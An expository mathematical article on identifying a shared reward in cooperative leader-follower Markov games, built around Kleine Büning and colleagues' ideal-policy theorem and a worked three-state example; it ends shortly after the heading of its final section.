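# When Cooperative Behaviour Identifies a Shared Reward up to Positive Affine Transformation

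## Who knows the reward, and what does the other agent see?

Two agents act in the same environment and collect the same reward, but only one of them knows what that reward is. The other never observes it and has to infer it from its partner's behaviour. This is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. Even flawless behaviour can reveal the reward at most up to a *positive affine transformation*, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives the agent no reason to act differently. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day of the week is warmest.

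*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proves that under strong assumptions a single well-chosen interaction can reach that limit. In its example, a person is trying to reach a target in a maze, and a helper can unlock doors but does not know where the target is. If the person walks left, the target may be on the left, or the helper may have opened only the left-hand door. The helper therefore has to take into account which doors it opened when interpreting the path, and it can choose doors that make the path reveal more about the target.

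In a Stackelberg game, one player, the *leader*, commits to a plan, and the other, the *follower*, responds to it. "Leader" refers only to the order of moves, so the helper is the leader here even though it knows less than its partner.

### States, policies and value

The model is a *Markov game*, in which several agents jointly steer a system from state to state. A *state* is everything about the present that matters for what happens next. In Maze-Maker, a test environment built by Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, two agents move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid that holds three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, each of which disappears once collected. A state consists of the cart's cell and the rewards that remain, so there are 49 × 8 = 392 states. At every step the leader unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, so it has six possible actions. The follower tries to push the cart north,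 east, south or west, and the cart stays where it is if that door is locked.

The game consists of a finite set S of states, a set A of actions for the leader, a set B of actions for the follower, a transition function T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the leader plays a and the follower plays b in state s. Both agents receive the same reward r(s), which depends only on the state s. The overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists other names for games with one common reward, including multi-agent MDPs and team Markov games. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the same kind of model with a single agent.

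The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. Equivalently, rewards can be added up without discounting in an episode that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.9, such an episode lasts ten steps on average.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write μ(a | s) for the leader's policy and π(b | s) for the follower's; the pair (μ, π) is the *joint policy*. Once both are fixed, the system moves from state to state at random in a known way. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the joint policy:

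P(s′ | s) = Σ_a Σ_b μ(a | s) π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards. It equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Treating V and r as columns with one entry per state, this reads V = r + γPV. Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

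The inverse exists whenever γ < 1, because the sum I + γP + γ²P² + … then converges to it. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. The value of s is the sum over states s′ of these visits times the reward at s′. Value is therefore linear in r, which makes the subject tractable.

### The order of play

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis divide the interaction into episodes. Both agents know T from the start, and the follower also knows r. An episode then runs as follows:

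1. The leader commits to a policy μ.
2. The follower sees μ and responds with a policy π.
3. The two carry out the joint policy until the episode ends, and the leader observes π in full.

Full observation in the last step means that the leader learns what the follower would do in every state, including states that the episode never visited. This assumption is reasonable if episodes are long, or if the leader repeats the same policy often enough to see the response in every state. Kleine Büning and colleagues also study a harder variant in which the leader sees only one trajectory, the states and actions that occurred. The leader does not see a reward in either variant.

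The follower's *best response* is a policy that maximises the expected discounted reward given μ. Finding one is simpler than the two-agent setting suggests. Suppose that in some cell the leader opens the north door with probability 0.7. A follower who pushes north there moves with probability 0.7 and stays put with probability 0.3, and for planning purposes it makes no difference whether a partner or a sticky hinge is responsible. Averaging over the leader's actions in this way gives the *induced transitions*:

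T_μ(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a μ(a | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Nothing else about the leader matters to the follower. The leader's policy depends only on the current state, so the history of play holds no further clue to what the leader will do next. The reward depends only on the state, so the leader's action affects the follower's income only by way of where the system goes. What remains is an ordinary single-agent MDP with states S, actions B, transitions T_μ, reward r and discount factor γ. The follower can solve it by comparing action values,

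Q(s, b) = r(s) + γ Σ_s′ T_μ(s′ | s, b) V(s′),

where V is the value of playing as well as possible from the next state on. A best response plays, in each state, only actions with the highest Q. When two or more actions are exactly level at the top, the state has a *tie*, and any choice among them is a best response. (Kleine Büning and colleagues also model a fallible follower, who plays better actions more often but not always.)

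By choosing μ, the leader therefore chooses the environment in which the follower acts, and Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the leader as a designer of MDPs. In the maze, the leader commits to a rule for the doors, which determines the maze the follower faces, and then watches the follower, who knows the target, walk through it.

### How this differs from watching an expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the single-agent problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and found that there are usually a great many, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose one, they added heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. The expert in that work acts in one fixed environment, and the learner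 can only watch. A learner who sees the expert enter the left-hand room cannot tell whether the expert likes that room or merely found the other door locked, and cannot unlock the door to find out. The leader can change the environment in this way.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a better-known two-agent version as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to act on what people around it value. A human and a robot play a Markov game with identical payoffs. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes, and both start from the same prior probability distribution over θ. In the general definition, both agents choose actions at every step. In the apprenticeship version, a learning phase precedes a phase in which the robot acts alone. Kleine Büning and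 colleagues distinguish their work partly by saying that the agents in the earlier paper take turns, which is true of the apprenticeship version but not of the general definition.

The deeper difference is in what the informed agent is trying to do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a solution is a pair of policies that is best for the two agents together, and such a pair can require the human to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

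For a human with θ = 0.49, making two staples on her own turn is worth 1.02 and making one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she cares mostly about staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn and gains her about 4 on the robot's. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human concerned only with her own turn would do so only at θ = 0.5. An observer who assumed she was concerned only with her own turn would wrongly infer that her θ was 0.5.

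The follower in Kleine Büning and colleagues' model does not teach. It maximises reward against the leader's current policy, and the model gives it no way to sacrifice reward in one episode so that the leader plays better in the next. The leader can therefore treat the follower's response as the solution to a planning problem in which only the reward is unknown. It needs no prior over rewards, because it can rule out every reward under which the response would have been a mistake. These deductions depend on the assumption that the follower behaves this way, and a human partner who knows that the helper is learning might well teach, like the human with the staples.

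Later work changes other parts of this setup. Many authors now call the setting of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales such games up to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, uses the term best response for the assistant's reply to a fixed human policy, so the uninformed agent is the one responding. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human moves first in each round. The assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it, then acts and observes the reward from its own action. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the example of the helper at the maze doors, but lets the two agents have different rewards and gives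 the learner access to its own. If the reward were shared, that access would reveal it immediately. In the present problem, the leader must infer the reward from the follower's policy alone.

### A game with three states

A game small enough to work by hand illustrates these definitions. It has three states, a true shared reward of r* = (0, 1, 3) and a discount factor of 0.9. The follower has two actions in every state. Action b1, the jump, leads to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, whatever the leader does. Action b2, the route, leads to the state chosen by the leader, who has three actions, one for each state.

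A leader that mixes these actions can give the route any distribution over destinations, and a different one in each state. If it plays its three actions in state s with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the induced transition probabilities there are (p₁, p₂, p₃) for b2 and remain (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for b1.

Suppose the follower always jumps. Let m be the average of the three values. Each state's value is its own reward plus 0.9m, and the average reward is 4/3, so m = 4/3 + 0.9m, which gives m = 40/3. The values are then V = (12, 13, 15). The follower should prefer the route only if it leads, on average, to something better than 40/3. This settles the follower's best response to a few simple leader policies, each of which uses the same rule in all three states:

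| Where the leader sends the route | Follower's best response | Values of states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always state 1 | Jump in every state | 12, 13, 15 |
| Always state 2 | Jump in every state | 12, 13, 15 |
| State 1 or state 3, probability 1/2 each | Take the route in every state | 13.5, 14.5, 16.5 |
| Always state 3 | Take the route in every state | 27, 28, 30 |

Now suppose the leader again does not know the reward. It sends the route to state 1 and sees the follower jump everywhere. The true reward (0, 1, 3) explains the jumping, but so does (0, 3, 1), which swaps the rewards of states 2 and 3. A leader who believed (0, 3, 1) would send the route to state 2. The follower would decline it and keep jumping, and from state 1 the pair would earn 12 instead of a possible 27.

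Observed behaviour directly shows only which rewards fit it, not which reward is true. Kleine Büning and colleagues call a reward *feasible* if the observed response is a best response under it in the environment that the leader's policy induced. The *feasible set* contains every reward that is feasible for all the policies and responses seen so far. The true reward always belongs to this set, provided that the follower does best-respond. Each new episode can only remove rewards from the set. A heuristic that selects one member, as in Ng and Russell's approach, yields a reward that fits the behaviour but may not be the true one. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead infers a structured set of feasible rewards from play in Markov games.

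Some rewards in the feasible set can never be removed. The reward (5, 7, 11) is twice r* plus 5, so it ranks all policies exactly as r* does, and a follower with this reward would respond to every leader policy as a follower with r* would. A constant reward such as (4, 4, 4) can't be removed either, because it makes all policies equally good, so any response is a best response. Aff(r*) denotes the set of positive affine transformations of r* together with the constant rewards. The feasible set contains Aff(r*) whatever policy the leader commits to. After the route to state 1, it also contains (0, 3, 1) and many other rewards, and the leader's task is to find policies whose responses rule out the rewards outside Aff(r*).

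## Which rewards make an observed best response optimal?

A candidate reward is feasible if the follower could not have gained under it by changing a single action, so the leader can test feasibility without solving the follower's planning problem. Over all states and actions, this condition is a set of linear inequalities in the reward. Ng and Russell derived these inequalities for one agent in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Kleine Büning and colleagues extended them to the two-agent game.

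### Deriving the inequalities

Fix the leader's policy μ and the observed response π, and let r be any candidate reward. As before, P is the transition matrix under the joint policy, and V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r is the value of π under r. Let P_b be the transition matrix when the follower plays b in every state, with entries P_b(s, s′) = T_μ(s′ | s, b).

Suppose the follower plays b once in state s and then returns to π. This one-step deviation is worth r(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, which is entry s of the column r + γP_bV. The derivation uses the standard MDP result that π is a best response if and only if no one-step deviation beats it in any state.

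If playing b once in s beats π, then playing b on every visit to s does at least as well as playing it once, so π is not a best response. Conversely, suppose that no one-step deviation beats π, and let π′ be any other policy, with transition matrix P′. Each row of P′ is a weighted average of the corresponding rows of the matrices P_b, so V ≥ r + γP′V in every state. Since P′ has no negative entries, applying this bound to the V on the right-hand side gives V ≥ r + γP′r + γ²P′²V. Repeating this step leaves a term γⁿP′ⁿV, which tends to 0 as n grows. The right-hand side therefore tends to r + γP′r + γ²P′²r + …, which is the value of π′, so no policy beats π.

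The rest is algebra. Below, ≥ means that the inequality holds in every state, and each line must hold for every follower action b.

1. V ≥ r + γP_bV, because no one-step deviation beats π.
2. r + γPV ≥ r + γP_bV, because V = r + γPV.
3. (P − P_b)V ≥ 0, after cancelling r and dividing by γ.
4. (P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, because V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

Each line also implies the one before it, so r is feasible if and only if the fourth line holds for every b. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove this in a single remark, by replacing the ordinary transitions in Ng and Russell's proof with the induced ones. This works because a follower who knows μ faces an ordinary single-agent MDP.

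In the third line, the reward cancels only because it depends on the state and not on the follower's action, and the division requires γ > 0. Kleine Büning and colleagues also allow γ = 0. The follower then cares only about the reward in the current state, which no action can change, so every reward is feasible whether or not it satisfies the inequalities.

If the follower plays a single action in each state, the inequality for that action is 0 ≥ 0, and each other action contributes one inequality per state. Maze-Maker has 392 states and four follower actions, so one episode gives the leader 392 × 3 = 1,176 inequalities in 392 unknown rewards.

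### What one inequality means

The entry of (P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ in row s and column s′ is the expected number of discounted visits to s′ if the follower sticks to π in s, minus the expected number if it plays b once and then returns to π. Both counts start from the next step. Multiplying the row by r weights each difference by the candidate reward of the state visited and adds up the results. The inequality holds when the visits that the follower gains by sticking to π are worth at least as much as those it gives up.

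In the three-state game, suppose that the leader sends the route to state 3 from everywhere and the follower always takes it. From the next step on, the pair then makes 10 discounted visits to state 3 and none to the others. If the follower jumps once and returns to the route, the next state is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and state 3 follows forever after. That gives 1/3 of a visit to state 1, 1/3 of a visit to state 2 and 9 1/3 visits to state 3. The row is the difference, (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and the inequality is

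2r₃ ≥ r₁ + r₂.

All three states give the same row, because each follower action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities from every state. The leader can infer from the follower's complete policy only that state 3 is at least as good as the average of the other two.

The true reward (0, 1, 3) satisfies the inequality, since 6 ≥ 1. The reward (0, 3, 1), which remained possible after the episode in which the leader sent the route to state 1, fails because 2 is less than 3. But the reward (0, 4, 3) also satisfies the inequality, since 6 ≥ 4, and it ranks state 2 first. A follower with this reward would value the three states at 27, 31 and 30 while taking the route. The follower would still rather go to state 3, worth 30, than jump to a state worth 29 1/3 on average. A leader who adopted (0, 4, 3) would send the route to state 2 in the next episode and do as badly as one who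 believed (0, 3, 1). *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this difficulty in the single-agent case, where feasible rewards agree on the observed behaviour but may lead to different policies in a new environment, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing a policy.

A follower who randomises gives sharper information. In any state, the rows for the different actions, weighted by the probabilities with which π plays them, sum to zero. So if all the corresponding inequalities hold, those for the actions the follower plays must hold with equality. For instance, a follower who sometimes took the route and sometimes jumped in state 1 would reveal that 2r₃ = r₁ + r₂. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the same condition, for games with a fixed number of steps, in terms of the *advantage* of an action,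 which is the gain from playing it once and then returning to the policy. A reward is feasible when the advantage is zero for the actions the expert plays and at most zero for the others.

### The feasible set as a cone

Every one of these inequalities compares a weighted sum of the rewards with zero. If a reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it, and if two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum. A set with these two properties is a *convex cone*. A reward is a point in a space with one dimension per state, each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the feasible set contains the points that satisfy every inequality. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the feasible cost functions (negative rewards) also form a convex cone when states and actions are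 continuous rather than finite.

With three states, we can plot the rewards in two dimensions. The entries of each row add up to zero, so only differences between rewards matter, and we can use the coordinates x = r₂ − r₁ and y = r₃ − r₁. The true reward is at (1, 3). The inequality from the route to state 3 becomes 2y ≥ x, a half-plane whose edge passes through the origin. The earlier episode, in which the follower declined the route to state 1 and jumped everywhere, gives the row (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the inequality r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁, or x + y ≥ 0. The rewards that are consistent with both episodes lie in the wedge where the two half-planes overlap.

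The rewards that explain a given episode form a cone. A feasible reward has to explain every episode, so the feasible set is the intersection of these cones, which is also a cone. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses the same intersection for a learner who shows one agent a sequence of different environments. The reward (0, 4, 3) is the point (4, 3) in the picture and lies inside the wedge, so neither episode excludes it.

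A second way to arrive at the cone starts from policies. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, given some starting distribution. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these visits times the rewards. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy is optimal for that reward when its point lies furthest in that direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the feasible set as the *normal cone* of the solid at the observed point, which is the set of all directions in which no other point lies further. The two descriptions agree as long as every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Randomised behaviour is informative because a policy that mixes several others lies on an edge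 or face of the solid, where fewer rewards make it optimal than at a corner, where a policy without randomisation lies.

### Searching the set with a linear programme

A *linear programme* maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve one with thousands of unknowns. Since the feasibility conditions are linear in r, the leader can use linear programmes to answer questions about the feasible set. To find out whether the route to state 3 shows that state 3 is at least as good as state 2, the leader can maximise r₂ − r₃ over all feasible rewards between 0 and 1. The maximum is 1/2, at the reward (0, 1, 1/2). Since this is positive, state 2 could still be better than state 3.

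A linear programme can also pick out a single reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the programme that Ng and Russell proposed. Its objective adds up, over the states, the margin by which the observed action beats the next best one. It then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards with many zeros, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. For the route to state 3, with a maximum size of 1, the objective is

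2r₃ − r₁ − r₂ − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|).

If λ is below 1, the solution is (−1, −1, 1). If λ is between 1 and 2, it is (0, 0, 1). Above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is (0, 0, 0), which makes every response optimal and so doesn't explain the observed one. The first two solutions lead the leader to the right policy, but both give states 1 and 2 the same reward because of the objective, not because of any evidence in the follower's response.

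Kleine Büning and colleagues instead draw the objective at random and consider only non-negative rewards that sum to 1. In the three-state game, the feasible rewards then form a triangle with corners (0, 0, 1), (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (0, 2/3, 1/3). A linear programme finds its maximum at a corner, so it returns one of these three rewards, each equally likely if the entries of the objective are independent draws from the same distribution. With two of the three, the leader goes to the wrong state. This does little harm in their algorithm, because the leader then plays the policy that suits the wrong reward and sees the follower's response.

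All of this relies on the model's assumption that the leader knows T. Komanduru and Honorio study the case where the learner has to estimate the transitions from samples. Their guarantee requires a reward whose absolute values add up to 1 and that satisfies every inequality by some positive margin. For the route to state 3, the largest possible margin is 2/3, which the reward (0, 0, 1) attains. The number of samples that suffices grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the guarantee fails when some inequality can hold only with equality. Even with a margin of 2/3, their formula gives about 209 million samples for a 95% probability of success in this three-state game. That number is sufficient, but so small a game surely needs far fewer.

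Large games raise a different problem because the list of inequalities grows with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can efficiently estimate the feasible set when the state space is large, even in linear MDPs, whose extra structure usually makes learning easier.

### Rewards that no response can exclude

Let k be a positive number and c any number, and replace r by kr + c, with c added in every state. Each step of play visits exactly one state, so the discounted visits from any starting state add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Adding c to every reward therefore raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), under every joint policy. The new value is

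kV + c/(1 − γ).

Replacing r with kr + c, where k is positive, multiplies the value of every action by k and adds the same amount to each. The added amount cancels when a follower compares two actions, so each inequality holds for kr + c exactly when it holds for r. If a reward is feasible, all its positive affine transformations are therefore feasible too, whatever policies the leader has played and however many episodes have passed. For example, the reward (5, 7, 11), which is 2r* + 5, satisfies 2r₃ ≥ r₁ + r₂ with a margin of 10, while r* has a margin of 5. With the route to state 3, it gives the three states values of 104, 106 and 110, which are twice their values under r* (27, 28 and 30) plus 50.

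Kleine Büning and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect, but they allow the multiplier in Aff(r) to be zero as well as positive, and a multiplier of zero gives a constant reward. Their lemma states that r is feasible if and only if every member of Aff(r) is feasible. This remains true, because a constant reward makes every response optimal and r is itself a member of Aff(r). In the proof, however, they claim that r and every member of Aff(r) have the same best responses. This fails when the multiplier is zero, because a response that is best for a constant reward need not be best for r. If the leader sent the route to state 3 and the follower jumped anyway, the jump would be optimal under the reward (4, 4, 4) but not under r*.

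The same slip affects their remark that every member of Aff(r*) leads to the same optimal joint policy. The remark holds for positive multipliers, but under a constant reward all joint policies are equally good, so a leader who adopted such a reward could just as well send the route to state 1. Their algorithm guards against this case. If the linear programme returns the constant reward, the leader draws a new objective and solves the programme again.

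A constant reward satisfies every optimality inequality as 0 ≥ 0, so an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with the reward r* would. Amin and Singh conclude that a method guaranteed to recognise constant rewards would misjudge some agents whose rewards are not constant. They therefore call a method successful if it recovers every non-constant reward up to a positive affine transformation, and they let it output anything when the true reward is constant. The leader in the three-state game must likewise assume that the follower's reward is not constant.

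Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *representational* and distinguish it from *experimental* ambiguity. The ambiguity between r* and 2r* + 5 is representational because the two differ only in units, so further episodes cannot remove it. The ambiguity between r* and (0, 4, 3) is experimental, and a better choice of leader policy can remove it.

Komanduru and Honorio exclude only the zero reward, which does not remove the degenerate cases. They sort inverse problems into three regimes, and in the first, no non-zero reward makes the observed policy optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, that regime is empty, because (1, 1, 1) is non-zero and makes every policy optimal. Replacing "non-zero" with "non-constant" makes the regime useful. Suppose the leader sends the route from each state back to itself, and the follower nevertheless jumps everywhere. The inequalities then require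 that no state's reward exceed the average of the three, so the reward must be constant. A leader who saw this and was sure the reward was not constant could conclude that the follower was not playing a best response.

### When an added constant changes behaviour

The argument that adding a constant c to the reward preserves best responses relied on the discounted number of steps being 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agents do. If their actions can end the game early, adding c changes each policy's value by c times the expected discounted length of the game under that policy, so the agents may have reason to prolong the game or cut it short.

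Suppose the three-state game ends as soon as the pair has collected the reward in state 3, and in every state the leader sends the route to state 3. Under the true reward (0, 1, 3), taking the route leads to a next state worth 3. A follower who jumps until chance brings the pair to state 3 can expect a next state worth 10/3, because it may collect the 1 in state 2 on the way, perhaps several times, so it jumps. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives (−1, 0, 2), so state 2 now adds nothing and state 1 gives a negative reward. The route leads to a next state worth 2, while jumping once and then taking the route leads to one worth about 1.53 on average, so the follower takes the route. Because the optimal response changes, a leader who treated the two rewards as interchangeable would misread it.

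*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same effect in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If adding a constant makes the reward for each step positive, the optimal policy avoids the goal to keep collecting reward. According to the paper, adding a constant does not change the optimal policy when all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Discounting is consistent with the spirit of this condition because it is equivalent to a random ending that neither agent can influence. Maze-Maker also meets the condition, because the cart keeps moving after it has collected the last reward.

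*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers a remedy for games that the agents can end, which is to add a state with reward 0 that the system enters when the game is over and never leaves. The altered three-state game then has four states and never ends. The true reward becomes (0, 1, 3, 0) and the shifted one (−1, 0, 2, 0), which are not affine transformations of each other. Fixing the reward at 0 after the game ends rules out adding a constant, so only the multiplier remains free.

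### One representative for each reward

Positive affine transformations of a reward do not change behaviour, so one member of each family can represent the rest. Amin and Singh subtract the smallest reward from the reward in every state, then divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest, so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. Both (0, 1, 3) and (5, 7, 11) become (0, 1/3, 1), while (0, 4, 3) becomes (0, 1, 3/4). For a constant reward this difference is zero, so they represent it by zero in every state. They prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with those states if and only if their normalised forms are the same.

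Kleine Büning and colleagues use a weaker normalisation, requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. This fixes the scale but leaves some freedom to add a constant. For example, (0, 1/4, 3/4) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) both meet the requirement and are positive affine transformations of r*. The members of Aff(r*) that meet it form a line segment from (0, 1/4, 3/4) to the constant reward (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is why their linear programme can reach a constant reward.

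When rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the non-constant rewards of a three-state game form a closed loop of six edges, one for each ranking of the states. Only the middle reward varies along an edge. Observing the route to state 3 leaves half of this loop feasible. Also observing the episode with the route to state 1 leaves a third, consisting of the whole edge where state 3 is best and state 1 is worst, plus half of each neighbouring edge. An ideal leader policy would leave only the point (0, 1/3, 1).

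## How can a single response rule out everything except affine transformations?

After two episodes of the three-state game, the feasible set was a wedge that still contained rewards such as (0, 4, 3). With a different policy, the leader could have narrowed it to Aff(r*) in one episode. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that such a policy exists under two assumptions:

- **(A)** The follower responds optimally.
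- **(B)** The leader can induce any transitions. Whatever distribution over next states one assigns to each state and follower action, some leader policy produces exactly those induced transitions.

Under assumptions A and B, there is a leader policy μ with a best response π such that the rewards feasible for (μ, π) are exactly Aff(r*). A leader policy with this property is called *ideal*. The theorem guarantees only that *some* best response to μ narrows the rewards this far, so if the follower has several best responses, the one it plays may not. Kleine Büning and colleagues themselves call assumption B very strong.

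The proof works backwards from the inequalities the leader wants to see, which only members of Aff(r*) satisfy, and constructs transitions under which a best response produces them.

### Half-spaces that leave only Aff(r*)

Let N be the number of states and **1** the reward that is 1 in every state. If r* is not constant, the rewards kr* + c**1**, for all real numbers k and c, form a plane through the origin of the N-dimensional space of rewards. Aff(r*) is the half of this plane where k is at least 0. The constant rewards form its edge, and the other half contains rewards such as −r*, which reverse the follower's preferences.

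The first step is to confine the candidate reward r to the plane. The dot product φ · r is the sum of the products of the entries of φ and r, and it is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular. There are N − 2 independent directions perpendicular to the plane, φ₁ to φ_{N−2}, and r lies in the plane exactly when φᵢ · r = 0 for each of them. But a follower who plays one action in each state supplies only inequalities of the form φᵢ · r ≥ 0, each of which allows a whole half-space of rewards.

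Kleine Büning and colleagues close this gap with a lemma. They add one more vector,

φ_{N−1} = −(φ₁ + … + φ_{N−2}),

so that all N − 1 vectors sum to zero. Suppose r satisfies the N − 1 inequalities. Then the numbers φᵢ · r are all at least zero, and they add up to zero because the vectors do. Each of them must therefore be zero, so r lies in the plane. Conversely, every reward in the plane satisfies all the inequalities with equality. The intersection of the N − 1 half-spaces is the plane and nothing else.

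With four states and the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), for example, the plane contains the rewards that give states 1 and 2 the same value and states 3 and 4 the same value. Two perpendicular vectors are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and minus their sum is (−1, 1, −1, 1). The three inequalities are

r₁ ≥ r₂, r₃ ≥ r₄ and r₂ + r₄ ≥ r₁ + r₃.

Adding the first two gives r₁ + r₃ ≥ r₂ + r₄, the reverse of the third. All three must therefore hold with equality, so r₁ = r₂ and r₃ = r₄.

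The lemma uses N − 1 half-spaces, which is the fewest possible. For their intersection to be the plane, every vector perpendicular to the plane must be a sum of non-negative multiples of their normals. Hare and Song (2015), in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets*, recall a result Davis published in 1954 that this takes at least n + 1 vectors in n dimensions. A set without superfluous vectors has at most 2n. Here n is N − 2, so the minimum is N − 1. The more obvious method of turning each equation into a pair of opposite inequalities uses the maximum, 2(N − 2). A follower with two actions supplies only N inequalities, one per state, so the obvious method uses all of them when there are four states and needs more than N when there are five or more.

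One inequality remains, and it has to select the correct half of the plane. Subtract the average reward from r* in every state and call the result w. Its entries sum to zero, so w · **1** = 0, and w · r* = w · w, which is positive because r* is not constant. For a reward in the plane, therefore,

w · (kr* + c**1**) = k(w · w).

The product w · r is non-negative exactly when k is. If φ_N is w or any positive multiple of it, requiring φ_N · r ≥ 0 therefore removes −r* and every other reward with k < 0. The intersection of the N half-spaces is then Aff(r*).

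### Transitions that produce the inequalities

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are φ₁ to φ_N. The leader now needs a policy for which the feasibility conditions read Φr ≥ 0. Suppose that the follower has two actions and responds with b₁ in every state. The feasibility condition from the previous section is then

(P_{b₁} − P_{b₂})(I − γP_{b₁})⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

Kleine Büning and colleagues make b₁ uniform, so that it leads to each of the N states with probability 1/N from everywhere, and they set

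P_{b₂} = P_{b₁} − Φ.

These are valid transition probabilities. Each row of Φ sums to zero, so each row of P_{b₂} sums to 1. The entries of P_{b₂} lie between 0 and 1 if those of Φ lie between 1/N − 1 and 1/N. Multiplying each row of Φ by a small enough positive number ensures this without changing the row's half-space. By assumption B, some leader policy induces both matrices.

The first factor in the condition is now Φ. The second factor has no effect, because the rows of Φ sum to zero. In the product ΦP_{b₁}, every entry is the sum of a row of Φ multiplied by 1/N, which is 0. Hence

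Φ(I − γP_{b₁}) = Φ − γΦP_{b₁} = Φ,

and multiplying both sides on the right by (I − γP_{b₁})⁻¹ gives Φ = Φ(I − γP_{b₁})⁻¹. The condition reduces to Φr ≥ 0, with no discount factor in it. The true reward satisfies it, so playing b₁ everywhere is a best response, and the only other rewards that satisfy it are the remaining members of Aff(r*).

The discount factor doesn't affect whether a follower does better by always playing b₁ or by playing b₂ once and then returning to b₁. The two choices may lead to different states on the next step, but the follower then plays b₁ in either case, which leads to each state with probability 1/N from any state. Expected rewards are therefore the same from then on, and the choices differ only in the expected reward of the next state. The discount factor multiplies this difference without changing its sign.

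The result requires γ > 0. Kleine Büning and colleagues also state it for γ = 0, but every reward is then feasible, as noted in the previous section.

The published proof has two slips in its notation, neither of which affects the argument. First, each φᵢ is said to have a 1-norm of zero, but the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is zero only for the zero vector. The entries of (2, −3, 1), for example, sum to zero, but its 1-norm is 6. The proof correctly uses the fact that the entries sum to zero. Second, the N rows are called an orthogonal basis, which they cannot be, because all of them are perpendicular to **1** and N − 1 of them add up to the zero vector.

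Kleine Büning and colleagues correctly observe that when the follower has more than two actions, every further action adds inequalities, so the feasible set can only shrink. But the leader must also make sure that b₁ remains a best response. If a third action in the three-state game led straight to state 3, the follower would take it and never jump. Amin and Singh avoid the same difficulty in their construction by making each spare action a copy of one of the two in use, and assumption B allows the leader to do this too.

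If r* is constant, Aff(r*) is a line instead of a half-plane, and it is likewise the intersection of N half-spaces, whose normals sum to zero. An example is the earlier episode in which the leader routed each state back to itself and the follower still jumped, because its three rows, (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), sum to zero.

### An ideal policy for the three-state game

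The three-state game already has the form the proof requires, with the uniform jump as b₁ and the route as b₂. The leader cannot alter the jump, so assumption B fails, but the construction does not require the leader to do so.

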